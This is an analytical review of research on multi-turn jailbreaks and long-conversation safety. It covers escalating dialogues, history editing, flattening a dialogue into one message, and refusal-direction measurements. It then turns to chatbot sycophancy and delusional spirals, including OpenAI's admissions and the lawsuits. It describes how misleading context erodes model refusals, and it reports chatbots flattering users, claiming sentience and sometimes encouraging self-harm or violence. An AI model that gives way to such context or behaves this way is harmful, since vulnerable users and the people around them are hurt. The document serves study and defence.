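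Anthropic's 2026 results suggest that more capable models aren't automatically steadier. In June, Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 comparable overall to Sonnet 4.6, although it tended to raise concerns about a request's purpose earlier in a conversation. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 over several turns, with replies sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable. In September, Mythos 5.1 matched Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests, but Anthropic found that it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Evidently, either multi-turn or single-message safety can worsen without the other doing so.

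Part of a deployed model's steadiness comes from outside its training. The claude.ai website gives the model standing instructions at the start of every conversation, including some about safety. Anthropic found that these instructions improved Opus 5's handling of harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. The software sends them again with each message, so they remain in the model's input late in the conversation. Developers building their own products on the model have to supply such instructions themselves.

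Comparing the two Opus models also gives a rough check on whether a change of manner predicts misuse. Opus 4.8 was among the models whose manner changed least in the main study by Ding and colleagues. When they extended the tests in September, Opus 5 changed more than GPT-6 or Fable 5.1, losing 1.20 points on the three-point scale. Yet Anthropic reports that the two Opus models were about equally safe in multi-turn conversations. The studies used different conversations and judges, but if becoming chattier about its tastes made a model much easier to misuse, Anthropic would probably have found some difference.

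## Does the conversation change the model's judgement, or only allow more attempts?

A model that refuses a request at turn 1 and helps at turn 12 may have come to interpret the request differently, or it may have had the same small chance of complying at every turn and the user kept trying until it did. Published success rates often fit both explanations. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) studied a model with circuit breakers, extra training meant to disrupt the model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful content. In earlier tests, this training had cut the success rate of unfamiliar single-message attacks to 3.8% on average, but an automated multi-turn attack succeeded in 54.2% of trials.

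It is tempting to conclude that conversation defeats the defence. But each trial allowed up to ten turns, and the attacker could also take back a turn and try again up to ten times. That makes as many as twenty chances. If each had worked 3.8% of the time, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success would have been

$$1 - (1 - 0.038)^{20} \approx 0.54$$

The close match is a coincidence, because the attacks were different and many of the turns weren't attempts at anything harmful. Still, a gap this large could appear even if the model judged every message as it would have at turn 1.

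### What each explanation predicts

Long conversations might produce more failures because they give the user more attempts. Safety training might also have less effect as the transcript grows, whatever it contains. Or the content and order of earlier turns might change how the model interprets a request, so that it treats the same request as more acceptable.

All three could be partly true. They make different predictions, though, about what happens when a tester changes one feature of a successful attack:

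| Change | If attempts matter | If the amount of text matters | If organisation matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the request instead of leading up to it | Success stays about the same | Stays about the same, if the text is as long | Falls |
| Shuffle the earlier turns | Stays about the same | Stays about the same | Falls |
| Remove the history but allow as many tries | Stays about the same | Falls | Falls |
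| Put the whole conversation into one message | Falls, because this is a single attempt | Stays about the same | Stays about the same, unless the model treats its own earlier replies specially |

No study has made all four changes on the same models and goals, so the evidence has to come from several experiments with different weaknesses.

### Asking again

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues ran the first comparison as part of their survey of attack methods. They tested four models on 100 harmful requests from the public collection JailbreakBench. In the first condition, the attacker asked once. In the second, it asked again after each refusal, up to ten times, with slightly different wording. In the third, it held a dialogue of up to ten turns that led up to the request. The final column below shows the calculated success rate for ten attempts if each were independent and as likely to work as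 the first.

| Model | Asked once | Asked repeatedly | Organised dialogue | Ten independent attempts would give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% | Over 99% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% | 72% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% | 40% |

Repetition added between two and six points, and the organised dialogue added between 35 and 59 more. Repetition added so little because a model that refused a request once usually refused it all ten times, so most of the variation was between requests, with very little between tries. The middle column was needed to rule out independent attempts as the explanation for the organised dialogues, because on three of the four models that explanation fits the first and last columns almost perfectly.

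However, the comparison is somewhat biased against the explanation that conversation only allows more attempts. All the repeated requests came in the same conversation, where each refusal stayed in the history and could reinforce the next. Ten separate conversations would have been a better test. Refusals are also usually short, so the organised dialogues probably contained more text, even though the conditions had the same turn limit.

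Scoring errors could also widen the gap. GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 to 5, and a single reply rated 4 or higher counted as a success. If it wrongly gave 2% of harmless replies a 4, about 18% of harmless ten-reply conversations would count as successful attacks. These errors would mostly raise the organised dialogue's success rate, because substantive replies on a sensitive subject are harder to rate correctly than plain refusals.

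*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that search budgets and the choice of judge change which attacks look strongest. The method behind these organised dialogues remained effective under a tight budget but lost most of its apparent success when three judges had to agree. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues used a different judging prompt from that method's own, so the loss does not apply directly to their results. Stricter judging would presumably lower the rates for direct and repeated requests as well. The advantage of organised dialogue over repetition is probably real, but the estimate of its size is not reliable.

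*MultiBreak* (2026) also reports that conversations exposed more failures than single prompts for the same harmful goals, even when each got only one attempt.

More attempts can help an attacker when they differ from one another. When Li, Wulianghai and colleagues gave an attacker more separate routes to the same goal, success rose on all three models they tested, though each extra route added less than the one before. An attacker that planned its next move from the model's replies also beat one with a fixed plan and the same number of turns and retries. Against Gemini 3.1 Flash, the most recent model in the survey's experiments, the success rate rose from 27% to 47%. An apparent change in the model can therefore be partly due to the attacker getting better at choosing what to say.

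### Does the order matter?

The same survey includes a test of whether the order of turns matters, using 50 harmful goals and seven open models. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues compared sequences with the same number of turns that either built up towards the goal, stayed mild throughout, or were shuffled.

| Model | Ordered | Repeated mild | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 96% | 96% | 24% |
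| Vicuna-13b | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |
| Average | 89% | 77% | 60% |

The ordered sequences clearly beat the repeated mild ones on only two models, Llama-3 and Gemma-2-9B, and clearly beat the shuffled ones on three. With 50 goals, chance can easily produce differences of about 15 points between mid-range rates. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues describe the ordered sequences as the most effective on every model, but these tied with the repeated mild ones on both Vicuna models and with the shuffled ones on Mistral.

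Llama-3 gives the best support for the organisation explanation, since ordered turns did far better than either alternative. But mild questions without any build-up also raised the rate to 46%, from a starting rate of about zero implied by the improvement the survey reports for them. The build-up added another 36 points, so more than half of the effect on this model came from something other than escalation. That might have been the amount of text, the extra attempts, or the subject of the mild questions. This experiment can't separate those, because it has no condition with ten turns on an unrelated subject.

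With Vicuna, building up to the request made no difference compared with staying mild, yet shuffling the user's messages cut success by about 70 points. The amount of text alone wouldn't explain this. One possible reason is that shuffling can draw an early refusal, which then stays in the conversation history. In that case, shuffling would reduce success mainly through the model's replies, and message order would have little direct effect.

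Li, Zhang and colleagues avoided some of this ambiguity by editing finished conversations. Their test program, STAR, produces conversations in which a model ends up helping with a harmful request. They then ran the counterfactual test on those conversations. Each edited history gets the same final question, so the number of attempts cannot explain the results.

Shuffling the earlier parts, tested with three different random orders, lowered compliance substantially, as did cutting each part to its first half or first 30%. Inserting a refusal lowered compliance at every position tested, most of all when the refusal came late or replaced the opening. An inserted refusal makes the transcript longer, so if length alone explained compliance, inserting one should have raised it.

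They also tried keeping only the end of the history. Compliance was higher when they kept only the last part than when they kept the last two, although two parts contain more text. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that intermediate turns act as noise when the opening is missing. They may be right, and the result is at least evidence against the idea that every additional turn makes the model a little more likely to comply.

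Like deletion, though, shuffling and cutting can make a transcript incoherent, so a model might help less because the user's request is no longer clear. A shuffled version that still reads as a natural conversation would be a better test, but it is hard to produce when each turn builds on the last.

### What remains without the history

Li, Zhang and colleagues also removed the conversation history completely. The attacker could keep trying, but each message reached the model without the earlier ones. Failures fell by 25.5%, more than after any other single change to their program. They conclude that the collapse of safety fundamentally depends on accumulated history.

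About three-quarters of the successful attacks did not need the earlier turns, which suggests that the conversation plays a more limited role. The full program had succeeded 94.0% of the time against the same model, Llama 3 8B, on the same 100 requests. Without any history, the success rate was 68.5% if the reduction of 25.5 refers to percentage points, or 70.0% if it refers to a share of the original rate.

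Removing the program's ability to retry a step cut failures by 19.7%, not much less than removing the history did. But without retries, more refusals stay in the transcript, so that figure reflects both fewer attempts and a changed history. The program also controls which of the model's earlier replies stay in the transcript, which a developer can do but someone using an ordinary chat website usually can't. The full rate of 94.0% may therefore overstate what a patient user could achieve by conversation alone.

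In the survey, repeating a request barely worked, while an organised dialogue worked very well. Yet STAR lost only a quarter of its successes when each message was sent without the conversation history. The results probably differ because the survey's repeated requests only reworded the bare question, whereas STAR's messages carried their own misleading context. If so, a model needs some context before it misjudges a request, but that context can arrive over ten turns or all at once.

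Results from the same paper support this. One of the single-message attacks that Li, Zhang and colleagues list succeeded on 70.5% of goals against GPT-4o, while two of the multi-turn attacks succeeded on only 46.0% and 17.5%. Their own multi-turn program succeeded on 94.5%, more than any single-message attack they list.

Putting a whole dialogue into a single prompt tests more directly whether turn-taking matters. *M2S* (2025) reports that a multi-turn jailbreak can still work when it is converted this way. Bullwinkel and colleagues put successful jailbreak conversations, including the model's replies, into one user message and found that the jailbreaks generally still worked and that the models' internal activity was nearly the same as in the original conversations. They infer that the models they studied don't give their own earlier messages more weight than the same words in a user's message.

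That finding rules out one plausible explanation for why conversations are dangerous, at least for those models. A person who has agreed to several small requests may feel bound to be consistent. If the effect similarly depended on the models identifying earlier concessions as their own, flattening should have weakened it. It did not, so the concessions apparently matter because of what they contain.

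Flattening a conversation into one message is not a practical shortcut, because the attacker has to supply the model's replies. In an ordinary attack the model writes those replies, and the attacker needs several turns to get them. A conversation can therefore be the easiest way to produce a misleading context, even when the model would respond just as badly to the same text in one message.

### One large shift or a slow slide

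If context changes the model's judgement, the change might build up gradually or happen almost at once. Li, Zhang and colleagues measured activity along the refusal direction in the last layer of Llama 3 8B. It was 2.35 for a blunt harmful request, while in their conversation it was 0.13 after the first turn, 0.08 after the second and −0.0081 after the third.

The readings fell at every step, but the first turn accounts for 2.22 of the total fall of 2.36, or about 94%. In the state-space picture, the model's state crossed the boundary on the first turn and moved only a little further after that. The paper's abstract describes a steady drift away from refusal, but Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude later in the paper that a failure does not require gradual erosion.

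The large drop is also hard to attribute to the course of the conversation because it compares two different messages. The 2.35 comes from the original request, while the conversation opens with a different message, when the model has no earlier turns to reinterpret. The drop shows that a reworded request with some context produces much less refusal activity than a blunt one, which a single-turn test could also have found. Only the later fall, from 0.13 to just below zero, could reflect earlier turns building up.

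The reading is also an imperfect guide to what the model will do. Another attack in the same study succeeded on 85.5% of goals against Llama 3 8B, yet the refusal reading was clearly positive in its strongest conversations, so a model can evidently comply despite a high reading. Ordinary technical and creative conversations can also have low readings, so a low reading doesn't necessarily mean the model is misbehaving.

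Bullwinkel and colleagues took a different approach. They started with five successful multi-turn jailbreaks, which they had carried out by hand because automated judgements didn't always match their definition of success. For each one, they gave the model the final harmful reply again, preceded by different amounts of the conversation, and examined the model's internal activity at each token of that reply. Because the reply stayed the same, neither the number of attempts nor the model's choice of words could affect the result.

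To interpret the activity, the researchers trained a small classifier on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single-turn exchanges. It separated new examples of the same kind with more than 99% accuracy, both for the ordinary Llama 3 8B and for the version with circuit breakers. They then measured the share of tokens in the final reply that the classifier marked as harmful. This share fell as they included more of the conversation, usually dropping sharply when they added just one earlier turn. With the full conversation included, the activity was closer to that of harmless exchanges. When they replaced the conversation with a direct statement of the goal, the activity moved back towards that of harmful exchanges.

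This is good evidence that context changes how these models represent the same words. It also helps explain the 54.2% success rate against circuit breakers, because a defence trained to react to harmful-looking activity is less likely to trigger if the activity looks harmless. The attacker's extra attempts may also have contributed to that rate, but they can't explain why the models represented a fixed reply differently.

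The classifier had learned only from single-turn exchanges, so it may mark fewer tokens as harmful because a multi-turn transcript is unfamiliar. The result would be much more convincing if the study had tested for this by placing the same replies after unrelated conversation of equal length. The flattened versions don't rule it out, since they are as long as the originals. The study also examined only five conversations, one of which didn't show the sharp drop. All five were successful attacks, so the study can't show how the activity differs when an attack fails.

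Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, provide something close to the missing control for the refusal signal. Their method intervenes when a model's activity points towards refusal on average across all its layers, and they tested whether an earlier turn would interfere with it. Before each of 200 harmful requests, they added one harmless question on a related subject, with Llama 3.1 8B's answer. The signal was positive for 93.0% of the requests without the added turn and 89.5% with it, a net drop of seven requests.

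A single related turn therefore doesn't make the signal disappear. The turn was ordinary conversation and the request after it was openly harmful, so the result suggests that the large drop in STAR depended on what the messages said rather than just on there being earlier text. However, two turns are far too few to test the effect of a long transcript, and Kwon and colleagues call the test minimal.

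Kwon and colleagues' drop from 93.0% to 89.5% and STAR's drop from 2.35 to 0.13 contradict each other less than they might seem to. Kwon and colleagues counted how often the signal was above zero, and a signal can lose most of its strength and still be positive, as STAR's readings of 0.13 and 0.08 were. The studies also defined the refusal direction differently and measured different layers, so their numbers aren't on the same scale.

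Together, the internal measurements suggest that the model's interpretation changes early and fairly abruptly. Similarly, Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depends mostly on the latest message. But the internal measurements all come from small Llama models released in 2024. The models in the behavioural tests are also old by now. STAR used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3, and the ordering test used Vicuna models from 2023.

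### Fifty turns of persistence

A first shift within a turn or two wouldn't rule out slow erosion over a much longer conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three open models on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request. Most jailbreak tests stop at the first success, but here the conversation continued after an unsafe reply.

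Salmani and Lewis count individual messages, so their depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first. At each depth they report the share of replies that a classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled safe:

| Model | Request | First reply | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
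| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

For the shorter conversations, both sides wrote two alternatives at every step, which produced 2,048 paths from each starting point. The team repeated this ten times. For the longer conversations, they sampled 2,500 for each model and request.

In this table, the average share of safe replies fell from about 96% at the first reply to 49% at the sixth and 31% at the fifty-first. If every turn had the same chance of an unsafe reply, the share would have stayed level. This rules out the simplest version of the attempts explanation.

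A more elaborate version is possible, in which a lucky attempt changes the conversation permanently. Suppose a conversation has a fixed chance of going wrong at each turn and never recovers once it has. To fall from 96% to 49% over five turns, that chance would have to be about 12.5% per turn. After another 45 turns, the share of safe replies would then be

$$49\% \times (1 - 0.125)^{45} \approx 0.1\%$$

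The actual share was 31%. Either many conversations recovered, some were much harder to derail than others, or the user's pressure became less effective. To tell which, we would need more than averages, such as a record of when each conversation first failed and whether its later replies were safe again.

About 47 of the 65 percentage points of decline came within the first five turns after the opening reply, and the remaining 18 or so took 45 turns. The decline was slower than the drop in the STAR readings, but still far from steady.

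Salmani and Lewis also classified the simulated user's messages. These generally became milder as the conversation went on, and after about 15 to 20 turns Llama Guard labelled roughly half or more of them safe for much of the remaining time, but the model's replies continued to get worse. If the model had been reacting only to how harmful the latest message sounded, its replies should have become safer too.

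This is some evidence that the earlier conversation has an effect, but a mild message can still ask for something dangerous. After an unsafe reply, "can you give more detail?" would look harmless by itself, and a model that answered it would be following the conversation as usual. The simulated user was also a safety-trained model and may have stopped playing its hostile role convincingly. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that indirect wording could make a harmful message look safe, and they don't claim to have identified the cause of the decline.

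Relying on a single judge is a bigger problem here than in a short test. Llama Guard may label a reply unsafe after fifty turns about weapons even if it would have passed the same reply at turn 1. The judge's labelling would then cause part of the apparent decline. It could also make the opposite error, since Chen, Wu and Hu found that filters miss more unsafe material as the text gets longer. Salmani and Lewis mention comparing labels based on the full conversation with labels based on the latest turn, but give no results.

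The medical request adds to the uncertainty because people can reasonably disagree about when information on medicines becomes unsafe. It also produced the lowest rate in the study, 15% for Gemma 4. The weapons request leaves less room for disagreement, and its lowest final rate was 36%. The averages for these two requests are fairly precise because they come from thousands of conversations, but they don't show how models would respond to other requests. The opening rates in the shorter experiment are less precise because they come from only twenty replies for each model and request.

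The study has no control conversations either. Fifty turns on a harmless subject, followed by the same request, would show how much of the decline comes from length. Replacing the model's unsafe replies with refusals as the conversation continues would show whether its own concessions lead to more unsafe replies. The results establish that these models became less reliable under persistent pressure, as measured by Llama Guard, but without those comparisons the results fit both the text explanation and the organisation explanation.

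### How far the answer goes

For the models in these studies, the conversation changes the judgement. Rewording a refused request rarely helped, and editing the history changed the answer to an identical final question. More attempts also help the attacker, but this effect is mostly separate. An attacker with more routes or better feedback is more likely to find a context that works.

The turns themselves may matter less than the word "conversation" suggests, however. Much of the effect remained when the history was removed or the whole dialogue was sent as one message, and the clearest internal shift came at the first turn. These models seem to have been poor at resisting misleading context in general, and a dialogue was one effective way to supply it. Judgement could also decline gradually over dozens of turns, but the only long study here cannot separate such a decline from the effects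 of length or of the judge.

Current frontier models may not have the same weakness. OpenAI reports better resistance for GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that the size of the effect has changed since most of these experiments. The most useful next test would compare long conversations with repeated fresh ones on a current model, using the same attacker and several judges.

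## Harm without an attacker or forbidden content

In August 2025, OpenAI gave an example of a danger its model might not recognise. A user who hasn't slept for two nights tells ChatGPT they have realised they are invincible and can drive around the clock, and a friendly, curious reply could encourage them. The user isn't trying to trick anyone, and neither message has to contain anything that a weapons or malware filter would detect. An exchange classifier would read the whole conversation, but it can only block what its developer can describe, and it is hard to define when a reply is going along with an exhausted person.

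A conversation with no attacker or forbidden content can still go wrong if the model's answers change as the text builds up, or if the model keeps agreeing with a user whose beliefs are becoming dangerous. The second problem is a form of sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear.

### Opinions that change with the context

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same question before and after giving them something to discuss or read. In the discussions, two models from different families debated a subject, or one tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. The subjects were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety requests that one model would help with and the other would refuse. In the reading task, models read up to 80,000 words of political writing, then answered 51 survey questions on matters such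 as gun control. In a research task, they searched the web for material themselves.

A stated belief was the model's choice between a supporting and an opposing statement. To measure behaviour, the team gave the model a task in which its choice of action or software tool implied a position, as choosing a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism. Another model judged which position the action implied. Each cell shows the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, then the percentage of actions:

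| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | Not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
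| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

Some of these changes may be due to chance. If a model picks a given side with probability $p$ each time it is asked, two independent answers will differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 18% when $p$ is 0.9. The main comparison has no condition in which the model simply answers twice, so nobody can subtract this background rate.

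Random variation can't explain all of the changes. Random answers would differ at most half the time, and GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its stated beliefs under persuasion. Its political answers changed only 1.7% of the time after research, which suggests that they are stable when little happens in between, so most of the 13.5% change after reading is probably real. Reading also tended to move stated beliefs towards the politics of the text. The evidence from actions is weaker. They changed about as often after research as after reading, with a gap of less than five percentage points for every model, and a high background rate of change would produce the same pattern.

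In the persuasion task, stated beliefs changed within the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew. A safeguard that checked only stated beliefs could therefore miss part of the change. Removing the persuasive passages may not help much either. In a smaller test, Geng and colleagues masked up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each survey question. After reading conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed its answer in 83% to 90% of cases, compared with 90% with the full text.

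### A stated belief and a changed disposition

A disposition is a tendency to respond in certain ways across many situations. Nothing in these experiments altered the models' weights, the numbers they learned in training. While one copy of GPT-5 was changing its mind in a debate, another copy with an empty context would have answered as before. Geng and colleagues define a shift accordingly:

$$p(y \mid x, \varnothing) \to p(y \mid x, c)$$

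Here $y$ is the answer, $x$ the question, $\varnothing$ an empty context and $c$ the accumulated text. The change lasts only while $c$ is in the model's input, unless a memory feature carries some of that text into another conversation. The same is true of persona drift, which activation capping is meant to limit.

The actions are some evidence that the change goes beyond words, but they came from the same context as the stated beliefs. To show a changed disposition in any stronger sense, researchers would have to test the model after the conversation had moved on to other subjects, or in a new conversation with memory switched on. Geng and colleagues measured the shifts immediately and left their persistence to later work. These models may instead have had a fixed disposition all along to give a lot of weight to whatever they had just read. This distinction is little comfort to a user in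 distress, because the user's beliefs can outlast the conversation.

### OpenAI's statement and what followed

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The company said that "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, which it didn't name, had led it to speak sooner than planned. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* reported the admission alongside a lawsuit by Matt and Maria Raine, who say ChatGPT assisted in the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. OpenAI also acknowledged a separate fault in its filters, which had let some content through because a classifier underestimated how serious it was.

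A week later, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. On 3 October it updated ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the updated model with the previous version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three categories. The share of responses that met OpenAI's standard rose from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, from 27% to 92% for other mental-health emergencies, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI also estimates that its latest models stayed above 95% reliability on a new set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures.

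Those scores came from OpenAI's automated graders. Clinicians who compared the update with GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses, a smaller improvement even though GPT-4o should have been a weaker baseline. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so part of the difficulty is that experts don't share a single standard.

OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to its standard tests for new models. ChatGPT can now carry safety notes between conversations. OpenAI reports that with these notes, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm tests that ran across several conversations.

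### What real conversation logs contain

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families did. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the majority of human raters 78% of the time. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient.

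The researchers checked every message labelled as suicidal or violent by hand. After the 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After 82 messages about violence towards others, it discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. The paper mostly reports that it encouraged violence in a third of cases, but one passage gives 17%. These users came forward because something had gone wrong, so the figures can't be used to estimate how common cases like theirs are. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

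*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models would do better by having current models answer messages from 589 excerpts of 18 users' chat logs. Each model saw the original transcript up to that point, including the old chatbot's replies. Behaviours such as endorsing a delusion appeared in 86.2% of the original replies and 15.6% of GPT-5.4's. This comparison overstates the progress, because the team had picked excerpts in which the old chatbot behaved badly. GPT-4o scored 50.3% when it answered the same messages again, which is a fairer baseline. Newer or larger models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.7 showed relationship-building behaviour in 27.0% of replies, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

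The excerpts had at most 20 messages. Adding 350 earlier messages before them raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. This is close to the counterfactual test, with a longer history as the only change. A further analysis controlled for how often the old chatbot had already behaved in the same way. Each 100 added messages still raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about four percentage points, but had no clear effect on sycophancy or active help with harm.

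The failure rates of 30% and 41% are not directly comparable with OpenAI's 95% reliability because the two tests count different things. In OpenAI's long conversations, users asked for instructions, and GPT-5.4 hardly ever facilitated harm in *DelusionEval* either. It failed more often to actively discourage harm, which is a harder task. The replay also left out ChatGPT's standing instructions, memory and routing.

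In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages from a simulated user who slid from odd experiences into psychotic ideas. Each message represented one day, and four trained psychology students rated the replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised a clinical concern on day 3 and GPT-4o on day 22. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Gemini 2.5 models never treated the situation as clinical, although DeepSeek-V3 mentioned professional help once, on day 3. GPT-5.1 Instant consistently identified the problem from day 21 but never advised the user to step away from the chatbot. Each model had only one conversation, so the exact days could easily differ on a second run.

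### What the lawsuits allege

Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had done so in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of advertising its products as safe when they were harmful. The states also cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to increase engagement and dependence. Private plaintiffs have brought negligence claims, many of which California courts are handling together. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated cases at the start of December. The families are now learning in court whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

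These are allegations that the research doesn't prove. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that "AI psychosis" isn't a recognised diagnosis and that nobody has yet established a causal link. A log can show what a chatbot wrote to a person who became ill, but not whether that person would have become ill anyway. Courts may still decide whether OpenAI was negligent or misled its customers, even if they don't settle whether chatbots can cause psychosis.

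### Is this a security threat?

On one view, this harm comes from the same weakness that attackers exploit. A user who sincerely believes something false can supply the same kind of misleading context as a liar, and the model may give it the same undue weight. OpenAI's practice fits this view. The company trains ChatGPT to notice both distress and harmful intent as they emerge, and says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

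*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental support. The study simulated 4,200 conversations of 16 turns, matching users who were distressed and delusional with users who were only distressed. When asked, the models recognised the distress about equally well in both groups. But in the most dangerous phase, the small model OLMo-3-7B directed users to help in 37.2% of its replies to those who were only distressed and in 8.3% of its replies to those who were also delusional. The more consecutive turns a model had spent accepting a delusional premise, the less likely it was to intervene. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that each unchallenged turn makes the next objection harder, much as gradual escalation is supposed to work. That remains a hypothesis, because a model that is agreeable to begin with would also accept more premises and intervene less.

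Others see this kind of harm as a matter of product design and care for users. Moore, Anthis and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots never express romantic interest or misrepresent their sentience, whatever the user's state of mind. They found that conversations continued more than twice as long, on average, after either side expressed romantic interest. This is a correlation, but it gives a company that wants engagement a reason to examine its own choices. Treating a frightened user as a suspect could also drive them away from the advice they need.

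The results support the design view more than its critics might expect. Four of the models that Sterna and colleagues tested never recognised the crisis during the 30 days, so they had little caution to lose. In *DelusionEval*, the failure rate was 30.0% with a short history and 41.1% with a long one, so nearly three-quarters of the final rate was present before the researchers added the long history. Long conversations make the problem worse, but much of it seems to come from how the models ordinarily respond.

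Whether this kind of harm is called a threat or a design fault matters mainly for what a developer does next. A developer who sees a threat will want to estimate risk as the conversation develops and intervene when it rises, while one who sees a design fault will want to change how the model behaves with everybody, including in the first few messages.

### Breaks, routing and a second look

ChatGPT already suggests a break during very long sessions, but OpenAI's October 2025 results do not separate the effect of these reminders from that of the new model. A pause may help the user, but the model gets the same transcript afterwards. A reminder based on session length would also miss someone who writes one message a day, like the scripted user in Sterna and colleagues' study. That study recorded whether models advised a break, but without real users it could not test whether taking one helps.

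**Routing.** Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that routing happens message by message and each switch is temporary. The replacement model continues the same conversation. *DelusionEval* comes close to testing this, because it also puts a new model into an old transcript. Delusional behaviour dropped from 50.3% for GPT-4o to 15.6% for GPT-5.4, which suggests that routing can help a good deal if the second model is better. Extra reasoning seems to matter less, since setting GPT-5.4 to reason at length lowered delusional behaviour by 2.6 points, which could be chance.

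A developer might forbid a chatbot to say anything false. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that this reduces delusional spirals but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose, for illustration, that five relevant facts each double the odds that a user's theory is true and five others each halve them. Together, the ten facts leave even odds unchanged. A chatbot that mentions only the five favourable facts moves the user from even odds to 32 to 1 without saying anything false.

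Before the reply, the model or a second model can assess the conversation in a separate step. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that users' delusional language built up substantially less when the model adjusted its replies to a running score of that language. Aquilina and colleagues compared several versions of this assessment on four open models. Assessing the user's distress made harmful replies less common in ordinary conversations, but not when the user was delusional. Writing a summary first made the models less likely to direct users to help, perhaps because the summary repeated the delusion. A fixed safety instruction made them more likely to direct users to help, but did not clearly reduce agreement with delusions. Only an explicit check for delusion, followed by guidance on how to respond, clearly reduced that agreement.

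The check itself was unreliable. One model wrongly flagged 62% of the turns in which a user was distressed but not delusional, and another missed 80% of the delusional turns. A review with a fresh context would go further by hiding some or all of the earlier conversation, so that the reviewer could not adopt the same premises. But the reviewer might then miss the warning signs too, and none of these experiments measured that trade-off. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of turns without the extra step, and adding it made no meaningful difference in preliminary tests. However, Haiku was noticeably more dismissive of users' feelings than GPT-5.5, so a model can avoid endorsing a delusion and still treat the person badly.

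## Can conversation monitors act in time without stopping ordinary users?

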